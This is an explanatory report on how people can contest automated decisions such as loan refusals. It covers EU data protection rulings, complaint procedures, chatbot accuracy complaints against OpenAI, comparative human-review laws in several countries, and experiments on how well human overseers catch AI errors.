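The right to sue a data protection authority would be of little use if courts could check only whether it had responded to a complaint. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse argued for roughly that limit in two cases about the credit agency SCHUFA. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), German courts had released two people, UF and AB, from their remaining debts after insolvency. The official website removed this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years, which the commissioner found lawful. When UF and AB sued, he argued that a complaint was merely a petition, so a court could check that he had handled it and reported the outcome, but not whether his decision was right.

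Authorities in some member states, including Germany, had long taken this view, according to noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in December 2023 (cases C-26/22 and C-64/22). It held that the complaints procedure is meant to protect people's rights effectively, and that national courts must be able to examine all relevant questions of fact and law. It also held that SCHUFA could not lawfully keep the information about the debts for more than six months.

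For the car loan applicant, full review means that a judge can re-examine the facts. If the authority accepts the bank's claim that an officer considered her file, she can ask the court to look at the records and decide whether the officer opened the file.

Authorities have more freedom in choosing what to do about an infringement. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) concerns an employee of a German savings bank who had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The bank reported this to the authority but not to the customer, TR, who found out by chance. The bank had disciplined the employee, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The authority took no measure against the bank, and TR argued that it should have imposed a fine.

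The Court held that a complainant has no right to demand a fine. An authority must act if a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy the infringement. In exceptional cases the authority may do nothing, for example if the company ended the infringement as soon as it found out and made sure that it would not recur.

The ruling gives the bank in the loan case a reason to correct its mistake early. If it corrects the applicant's record, reopens her application and repairs the software, the authority may reasonably close the case without a penalty. If it corrects only her record, the authority would find it harder to justify doing nothing, because the software would still misread other people's parental leave.

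### Five weeks or nineteen months

The Hesse authority decided TR's complaint in 38 days. He then waited more than four years for the Court of Justice's ruling, after which the case went back to the German court. How long a complaint takes therefore depends heavily on whether anyone challenges the result.

Cross-border complaints can be slow even without a lawsuit. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a Dutch user's complaint against OpenAI. In June 2023 the user asked OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of any of their personal data used to train its models, and whether it considered any of its processing to fall under Article 22. The user was dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October. The Dutch authority transferred the complaint to the Irish authority on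 2 April 2024. The Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI about it on 25 September, almost a year after the user complained, and OpenAI replied to the user three weeks later.

The user was still dissatisfied and also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI said it would filter the user's verified personal data from future training runs and would not train on content from their account. The Irish authority asked the user to get in touch if this was not enough, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It signed the record on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the complaint.

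The user received a copy of their data and a promise about training. The authority considered the complaint fully resolved, but the official summary of OpenAI's replies includes no answer to the question about Article 22. Treating silence as agreement saves the authority work, but some people stop replying because they have given up. A Dutch user who wanted to contest the procedure would have had to apply to the Irish High Court.

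The Irish authority is receiving cases faster than it can close them. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases from individuals, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, up 12%, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026). Des Hogan, who chairs the authority, said that many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports a similar trend at other European authorities. Language models help people who could not otherwise have written a complaint, but officials need more time to read a 40-page submission about one wrong employment date than a one-page letter.

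### New deadlines for cross-border complaints

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets deadlines for cross-border cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to complaints lodged from 2 April 2027. According to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, the authority that receives a complaint must declare it inadmissible within two weeks if required information is missing, and does not have to let the complainant add the missing information. Someone complaining about a right such as access or correction must first have made a request to the company. The authority must pass an admissible complaint to the presumed lead authority within six weeks, unless it can resolve the matter early.

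The lead authority has 15 months from the confirmation of its role to submit a draft decision, or 12 months under a simplified procedure. It can extend the 15 months by 12 in exceptionally complex cases. Six weeks would have been much faster for the Dutch user, whose complaint spent six months at the first authority. But a complaint that used the full 15 months would take about as long as theirs did, and a late decision remains valid. The new rules make the biggest difference to complaints that now go unanswered for years.

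Complainants also gain the right to comment before an authority rejects their case, and to see the file if the decision may harm their interests. An authority may close a complaint about a person's rights early if it has evidence that the infringement has ended. The complainant then has four weeks to object. Matheson points out that early closure, unlike Irish amicable resolution, does not require the two sides to agree.

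None of this applies to a purely domestic dispute like the car loan.

### When a complaint is "excessive"

Authorities can already charge for complaints that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or refuse to handle them. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which one man had sent the authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show that he had an abusive intention.

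The Council of the EU's drafts of the Digital Omnibus would add a test of abusive intention to the GDPR, both for requests to companies and for complaints to authorities. The Council said in April 2026 that it aimed to align the two. Its May draft gives examples of abuse, such as sending large numbers of nearly identical requests solely to harm a company, or provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. The draft adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

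Stopping people from manufacturing infringements for money is reasonable, but one of the examples is riskier because it covers a person who makes a request while offering to withdraw it in return for some benefit. If the applicant wrote, "Correct my record and approve the loan, and I will drop my request", the bank could cite this example against her, although she would only be proposing a settlement. The authority should still ask whether she wanted her data corrected. The text could avoid the problem by excluding offers to settle a genuine dispute.

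### Fines for unexplained refusals

Authorities have fined German financial companies for failing to explain automated refusals. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a company that had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them enough information. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process. The company accepted the fine, which was nearly two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines the authority had imposed so far that year.

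In a similar case in Berlin, Deutsche Kreditbank automatically rejected a customer's credit card application despite his good credit history and high income, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. He asked for the reasons and then complained. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined the bank €300,000 for breaching the rules on transparency, access to information and safeguards for automated decisions. The city's summary, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, says the bank had refused to give him comprehensible information about the rejection.

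Both fines were for the missing explanation, not the rejection itself. An authority can establish that an explanation is missing quite easily by reading the bank's reply, which the customer already has. To establish that nobody meaningfully considered an application, it needs evidence from inside the company. The Dutch authority's fine against Uber shows that an authority can also act on missing human involvement. Even a large fine does not reopen the complainant's application.

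### False statements by chatbots

In March 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained about the answer ChatGPT gave when he asked who he was. According to Fortune (2025), the answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, attempted to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer contained his full name and details that resembled his real life.

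Article 22 of the GDPR gives Holmen no right to human review of the false answer, because it is an output rather than a decision and no organisation has refused him anything. An employer who believed the answer and rejected him would be making a decision, which he could challenge if he found out about it. Without such a decision, he has to rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) and the rights to correction and erasure in Articles 16 and 17. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf in Norway, is about accuracy. The organisation wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

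noyb had brought a smaller case in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the organisation's founder. ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI told him that it could not prevent this. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts, not correct the data.

It is not settled whether a made-up statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, treats this as the harder question and argues that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A story in which Holmen fights a dragon should not count as a claim about him. But Holmen's case seems clear, since the AI's answer presented a crime and a criminal sentence as facts about a named man. A statement cannot fall outside the GDPR just because it is false,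 since the right to correct inaccurate data would then have nothing to apply to.

Deciding what OpenAI must do is harder. A bank can change one field from "unemployed" to "parental leave", but a language model generates text from patterns in its training data, and the false sentence may not exist anywhere until someone enters a prompt. OpenAI told the Dutch user that it has no index of its training data by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find everything about someone.

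It would be better to judge correction by what ChatGPT produces than by whether a stored record has changed. OpenAI could argue that it has no record to correct, but if the principle covered only stored records, a company could avoid it by generating false statements afresh each time. If ChatGPT stops producing the murder story in response to ordinary questions about Holmen, he has most of what correction is meant to achieve. A filter on his name might do this, but it could also block true information about him.

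OpenAI may already have reached this result by accident. heise online reports that ChatGPT no longer gives the story because it now searches the web for his name. noyb suspects that the data behind the false answer is still in the model, so the story might return if the search is off or finds nothing. The authority would need to test this with many differently worded prompts, because ChatGPT's answers vary and one correct answer proves little.

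A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not solve the problem either. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, a task force of European data protection authorities found that OpenAI's transparency measures help avoid misunderstandings but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. That view is sensible, since readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence about Holmen is false.

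The Irish data protection authority now leads on both complaints. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority tried to settle the birth-date case, then found that it was not solely responsible. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025 and was still pending that December. The Irish authority has led on Holmen's case since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. The new deadlines will not apply to either case, because both men complained before April 2027.

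### Suing the organisation

People can go to court without first complaining to an authority, and they can pursue a complaint and a lawsuit at the same time. Article 79 lets them sue a company that has infringed their GDPR rights, either where the company has an establishment or, normally, where they live. If courts in two member states have cases about the same processing by the same company, Article 81 allows the court that received its case later to suspend it.

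A court can order a bank to correct its records, explain a score or provide human intervention. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR itself does not entitle people to a court order preventing future unlawful processing, but that national law may. An applicant who wants to stop the bank from repeating its mistake would have to check her country's law.

Article 82 adds a right to compensation for financial and non-material damage. The Court of Justice explained its limits in May 2023 in a case about Austria's postal company, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies. One man, upset by the party the algorithm had linked him with, claimed €1,000. The Court held that claimants must show that the infringement caused them damage, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In 2024 the Court added that an apology can be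 sufficient compensation for non-material damage if it makes up for the damage in full.

A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The bank probably could not do this by blaming the software supplier, because the bank chose the system and is responsible for the accuracy of the data it uses.

**Collective actions** make it practical to claim small losses. A person can authorise a non-profit body to sue on their behalf, and the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets designated organisations seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers, including for infringements of the GDPR. National rules determine whether people must join an action or are included unless they opt out. This difference matters because many people wrongly refused a loan do not know that they have a claim.

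### The refused loan, route by route

Suppose the applicant writes to her bank on Monday 7 December 2026. Her country has passed its consumer credit law, and the bank operates only there.

| Route | What it can give her | How fast | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | A corrected record, an explanation, a new decision and the loan | Normally one month for GDPR requests; no set deadline for the credit review | None |
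| Data protection authority | An order to correct, explain or provide human intervention | No fixed deadline; news within three months | None |
| Financial supervisor | Mainly action on the bank's practices or software | No fixed deadline under the AI Act | Usually none |
| Court | Orders enforcing her rights, and damages | Often months or years | Court and lawyers' fees, and in many countries the bank's costs if she loses |

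**The bank** comes first because only it can readily give her the loan. She asks it to correct her employment record, explain the score and review the refusal, and attaches her employer's letter. The correction would lift her score above the bank's threshold, so an officer could settle the matter that week. The bank has until 7 January to answer her GDPR requests, though it can take up to two more months for complex ones if it tells her by then.

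The data protection authority is useful if the bank refuses or does not reply. If she complains on 8 January and has heard nothing by 8 April, she can sue the authority for inaction. If the authority acts, it can order the bank to correct the record. The car will probably have been sold to someone else by then, but the correction may help with her next application. The authority may also be able to order human intervention, unless an officer had already meaningfully considered her application. In that case, her right to a review comes from consumer credit law, which another authority may enforce.

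**The financial supervisor** may be that authority, depending on the country. It could look into why the bank sent refusals without mentioning automated processing or how to contest the result. It will normally also receive complaints about the scoring system under the AI Act, but it cannot enforce the high-risk duties yet. She can write to the supervisor and the data protection authority at the same time, since neither has to wait for the other. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires countries to provide out-of-court dispute resolution. If the national scheme accepts disputes about refused applications, using it may be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit.

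**A court** is worth considering if the mistake cost her money. If she borrows the €9,000 elsewhere over four years at 11% interest instead of the 7% her bank would have charged, she pays about €820 more in total. The explanation is her best evidence, because it shows she would have passed the bank's threshold if her record had been correct. She still has to persuade the court that the bank would then have lent to her. A court is unlikely to order the bank to grant the loan, because lenders are generally free to choose their customers, within limits such as discrimination law.

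A lawyer could easily cost more than €820, so she might sensibly drop the claim unless she has legal insurance or can use a cheap small-claims procedure. But if the same fault affected 1,000 applicants, and 400 of them borrowed elsewhere on similar terms, their losses would total about €328,000. A consumer organisation could reasonably bring a case over that amount.

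## How other countries draw the right to human review

A borrower in London, Denver or São Paulo whose bank mistook her parental leave for unemployment would have different rights from the applicant in the EU. Her rights would depend on whether local law lets companies automate serious decisions at all, whether a person must carry out the review, whether she keeps the right to review when software only assisted an employee, and whether she can enforce that right herself. A law can be generous on one point and still give her very little because of another.

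### Automation banned by default or allowed with safeguards

EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. The UK inherited that rule but has largely abandoned it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles. A British bank that wants to refuse loans automatically no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

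The bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, "obtain human intervention" and contest the result. These safeguards cover every solely automated decision with significant effects, including decisions authorised by legislation, for which Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify the safeguards. Someone who loses a welfare benefit through an automated decision may therefore have a clearer right to a human reviewer in the UK than in the EU, although the UK permits more automation.

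California also permits automated decisions but lets some people opt out in advance. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about employment, finance, housing and education, according to the National Law Review. A business must notify people before it uses the technology and let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. Secure Privacy's *CPRA ADMT Regulations 2026* stresses that this reviewer must have real authority to override the result. An employer that expects 200 of 1,000 job applicants to opt out, but only 50 rejected applicants to appeal, has a reason to offer the appeal, since its staff would have fewer applications to review.

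Brazil's data protection law permits automated decisions and lets people request a review afterwards. South Korea's lets people refuse some fully automated decisions, but generally not those a company needs to make a contract with them. This exception probably covers most loan decisions.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Canadian federal agency must complete an impact assessment before it uses an automated system. The result determines the system's impact level and which requirements apply. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

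### Whether a person has to do the review

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". A presidential measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and the veto stood. Article 20 now lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including those that define their credit profile, but does not specify who or what must do the review.

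A Brazilian bank could therefore run the application through software a second time. If it first corrected the borrower's employment record, she would pass the threshold. Software can rescore a corrected application as well as a person can, and faster. But if she argued that a perfect payment record should outweigh two years of irregular work, the software would weigh the facts as it did before and refuse her again. To request a correction, the borrower also has to know which fact is wrong. Article 20 helps by entitling her to information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets.

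South Korea's credit information law has a similar gap. It lets borrowers correct the data behind an automated credit assessment, submit favourable information and ask for a new calculation, but software can handle all of these requests.

A pending Brazilian bill on AI would restore human review for high-risk systems. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024) and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In late May 2026, the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) still expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda, and warned that the bill could undermine the legal certainty it promised. The Senate's version provides for human review of decisions but takes into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A company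 could use that qualification to argue that human review of every disputed small loan is unreasonable.

The UK and California require a human reviewer. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, said the reviewer needs much the same authority and information as under the EU's guidelines, and should also be trained in the system's limitations. The ICO wants organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

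### Decisions in which AI only assisted

Under the UK act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The EU's guidelines and case law already used a similar test, but the UK has put it in the statute.

Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should review every decision before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, understand the system and be able to change the outcome. An officer who spot-checks one refusal in 20 is therefore not meaningfully involved in the other 19. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example, software flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the clocking-in records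 before deciding to give a warning. That decision is not solely automated.

The guidance also separates making a decision from mechanically applying a rule that a person has already set, such as rejecting a type of payment card a shop does not accept. A bank might argue that its threshold score of 450 is such a rule. That argument should fail, because the software first evaluates the applicant to produce the score, and the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which applied a fixed formula to people's income, would be a harder case. It should still count as making decisions, because it reached a conclusion about what each person had earned and owed.

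Section 80 of the UK act also sets separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. Police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected does not have to request this review and may not know about it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even if none did.

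These rules are not quite settled. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular kind of check does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The guidance is also still a draft, and the regulator will withdraw the previous version only when the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

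California considered covering decisions made with the help of technology, then narrowed its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that substantially facilitates human decision-making, which would have covered many scores that an employee reads before deciding. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The final rules cover only technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Consumer Reports (2025) argued that the agency's revised definition left many Californians unprotected. It also wanted the agency to restore a reminder, after an adverse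 decision, that people can ask how the business used the technology. The reminder would have been a simple way to reach people who do not know they have anything to challenge.

Colorado's test is wider than California's. Its new statute, SB 26-189, applies when automated technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). If a loan officer reads the file but gives the score considerable weight, the decision could fall outside California's rules and still be covered by Colorado's.

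Canada's directive goes further still. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies it to "both full and partial automation", even if an officer makes the final decision. This avoids the problem in EU law, where careful human involvement before a decision can remove the right to a review afterwards. The broad scope is workable partly because the directive's requirements vary with impact, so a minor system that assists an officer does not need the same safeguards as one that decides visa applications.

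South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates AI systems, as the EU's AI Act does. Operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan screening, must provide a "meaningful explanation" of the results and the main criteria, protect users and arrange human oversight (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The act does not give someone refused a loan the right to have a person decide again.

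### Who can enforce the right

In the UK, a borrower can sue the bank as well as complain to the regulator, though the complaint may not achieve much. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action. People in Brazil can also go to court. If a company there withholds its criteria as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

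Colorado's new law gives people rights, but EPIC, an American privacy organisation, points out that only the attorney general can enforce it. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. That could deter a bank from ignoring thousands of requests for review, but a single borrower whose request it ignored would have to rely on the attorney general to act.

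Californians cannot sue to enforce California's rules on automated decisions, but the state's privacy agency must tell anyone who files a sworn complaint what it has done or plans to do, and why. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act does not require authorities to give complainants this information.

South Korea relies on corrective orders from the authorities. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it also requires operators of high-impact AI to post the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise the system, on their premises or website. The EU's AI Act does not require this. The borrower would at least know whom to call, but that person may have no authority over her loan.

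Canada's directive is an internal government policy, so people normally challenge the decision itself, through any available appeal or in court. The agency must tell them about these options.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence could eventually set an international minimum standard for complaints and remedies. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. If a system could significantly affect human rights, people must receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by it and have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards but does not expressly guarantee a human reviewer.

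The convention cannot be in force in December 2026. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, and then a wait of at least three months. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU. Even if four countries had ratified the next day, the convention could not take effect before 1 February 2027. The UK, Canada and the United States have signed but not ratified, and neither Brazil nor South Korea appears on the list.

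The convention may add little for borrowers even then, because countries can choose how to apply it to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act and other existing laws, so the convention is unlikely to give a borrower who is refused a loan there a new right against her bank.

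### What the refused borrower could demand

Suppose banks in each of these places refuse the same loan in early December 2026, using software alone.

| Place | Rules in force | What she could demand |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | New Articles 22A to 22D, since February 2026 | Information about the refusal, a chance to respond and a human review, normally within a month |
| California | Regulations in effect, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply | No opt-out or human appeal yet, and probably none from a bank later |
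| Colorado | None yet; the new law starts on 1 January 2027 | Nothing under the new law for this refusal |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, since 22 January 2026, alongside data protection and credit law | An explanation, correction of her data and a new calculation |
| Brazil | Data protection law; the AI bill is pending | A review, possibly by software, and information about the criteria |
| Canada | Directive for federal agencies | Nothing under the directive, because the bank is private |

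The California entry reflects an exemption in the underlying privacy statute for personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. The regulations expressly cover lending, but the exemption includes most of what a bank collects from a consumer applying for a loan. A job applicant would benefit more from the regulations. Federal credit law entitles borrowers throughout the United States to the specific reasons for a refusal and lets them dispute errors in their credit reports, but it does not give them a general right to have a person reconsider the loan.

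Colorado's new AI law covers lending, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. A bank covered by the law would have to explain a loan refusal within 30 days, and the borrower could correct her data and in some cases obtain human review. She would first need to check that the law covers her bank, because EPIC reports that many industries likely to use the technology are exempt.

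South Korea's rules are in force, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, but Chung (2026) mentions a one-year grace period. The borrower's bank may be more willing to correct her record under the older credit law than to provide everything the AI Basic Act requires.

In Canada, she would be better off disputing a federal benefit than a loan. If an agency's software wrongly reduced her benefit, the directive would apply even if an official had signed the letter. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists June 2025 changes that strengthened transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability.

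### Permission beforehand or review afterwards

The UK government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation while keeping robust safeguards, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The ICO writes in *What is ADM?* (2026) that automation can help organisations decide faster and more consistently, using criteria they can audit and improve, and can help small companies serve more customers and compete with larger ones.

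Reviewing only the disputed decisions also takes far less work. The lender in the earlier example refused 20,000 people, of whom 1,100 asked for a review. At ten minutes per file, a person would need about 3,330 hours to check every refusal, but about 180 hours to check the disputed ones. The lender could use some of the savings for longer reviews or cheaper loans.

Brazil's president defended his veto on similar grounds, arguing that compulsory human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. This is a serious objection to reviewing every refusal, but a much weaker one to reviewing refusals only on request, which in this example takes an average of 33 seconds per refused applicant.

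Allowing most automated decisions may also make companies more honest about using them. In a country that prohibits most automated decisions, a bank has a reason to pretend that an employee took part. It has less reason to pretend where automation is allowed, although it can still avoid the safeguards by claiming human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, while the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement.

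One argument for requiring permission beforehand is that it also protects people who never ask for a review. The ICO warns that profiling is often invisible, that errors can quickly affect many people, and that people in precarious financial situations may be less able to challenge a decision. In the lender example, review on request does not help the 1,800 wrongly refused people who never complained. If the lender had to justify automation in advance, a regulator could intervene on behalf of all 20,000 people before any of them noticed a mistake.

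Review can also come too late. A bank can reconsider a loan next month, but a landlord may have let the flat to someone else by then. Colorado's original 2024 law put more weight on preventing harm, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new version drops the duty to conduct impact assessments. Technology companies had complained about the cost, and many in the industry warned that companies would avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Those costs are real, but a review can find a problem only after someone complains, and an assessment might have found the one with parental leave before the first refusal.

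Canada requires a human decision-maker only where the impact of a decision is high. Each agency assesses its own systems with a common questionnaire and must publish the result. This seems the most sensible arrangement, but it would be harder to apply to private lending. A bank would have a commercial interest in giving its own software a low impact rating, and the right rating might differ from one customer to the next. A refused car loan is an inconvenience for many applicants, but it is more serious for someone who needs the car to get to work.

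## Whether human overseers and reviewers catch errors

All these laws rely on people to notice when an AI system's output or a disputed decision is wrong. The evidence on overseers comes mainly from experiments in which researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. In these experiments, overseers missed many errors and added some of their own. The main evidence on reviewers is how often they reverse decisions on appeal. They reverse a large share of the decisions that reach them, but most people never appeal.

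### Hiring and lending with a biased system

The experiment closest to a loan officer's work comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and paid the professionals based on the performance of the applicants they chose.

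About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI model that took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" model that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

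Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

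Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. The model's influence was weak, but it still reversed the direction of the gender bias because it pushed thousands of choices the same way.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their evidence is mixed, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. The experiment gave participants a financial reason to discriminate, since the generic model predicted performance somewhat better. That makes it a harsh but realistic test of oversight. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view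 of fairness.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger deference to AI. The study put 528 people through a total of 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, they read five CVs and picked three candidates to interview. The CVs were of similar quality, and names and club memberships indicated each candidate's race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference.

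The way the CVs were matched probably explains part of the gap between 55% and 90%. When candidates are equally good, each choice that follows the AI looks defensible, and the bias shows only across many choices. The professionals in Italy and Germany compared applicants who differed visibly in education, income and interview score, which gave them more reason to disagree with the AI. A recruiter choosing from a shortlist of similar candidates is less well placed to catch its bias.

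### Programmers and doctors checking language models

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks in two rounds. In each round, one program was correct, one visibly failed an automatic check, and one passed the check but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

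Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but in the first round they fixed only 10 of the 36 hidden faults. After seeing how their programs had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round.

Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed in a program with a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped: beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for lending, a bank should choose overseers who are good at assessing borrowers, because training in the software will not make up for lacking that skill.

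Doctors did better in a larger study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts also make it possible to work out how the doctors handled the model's mistakes.

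| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (644 cases) | 577 | 67 |
| Model wrong (92 cases) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors avoided about a third of the model's errors, but they gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the model was right. Although the model helped the doctors, their oversight made the results worse. The model alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors who used it.

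The doctors were more likely to give up a right answer when the model's wrong answer appeared to have a source behind it. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer before the model gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the model's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A loan officer who sees a low score next to a plausible list of reasons may be just as easy to persuade.

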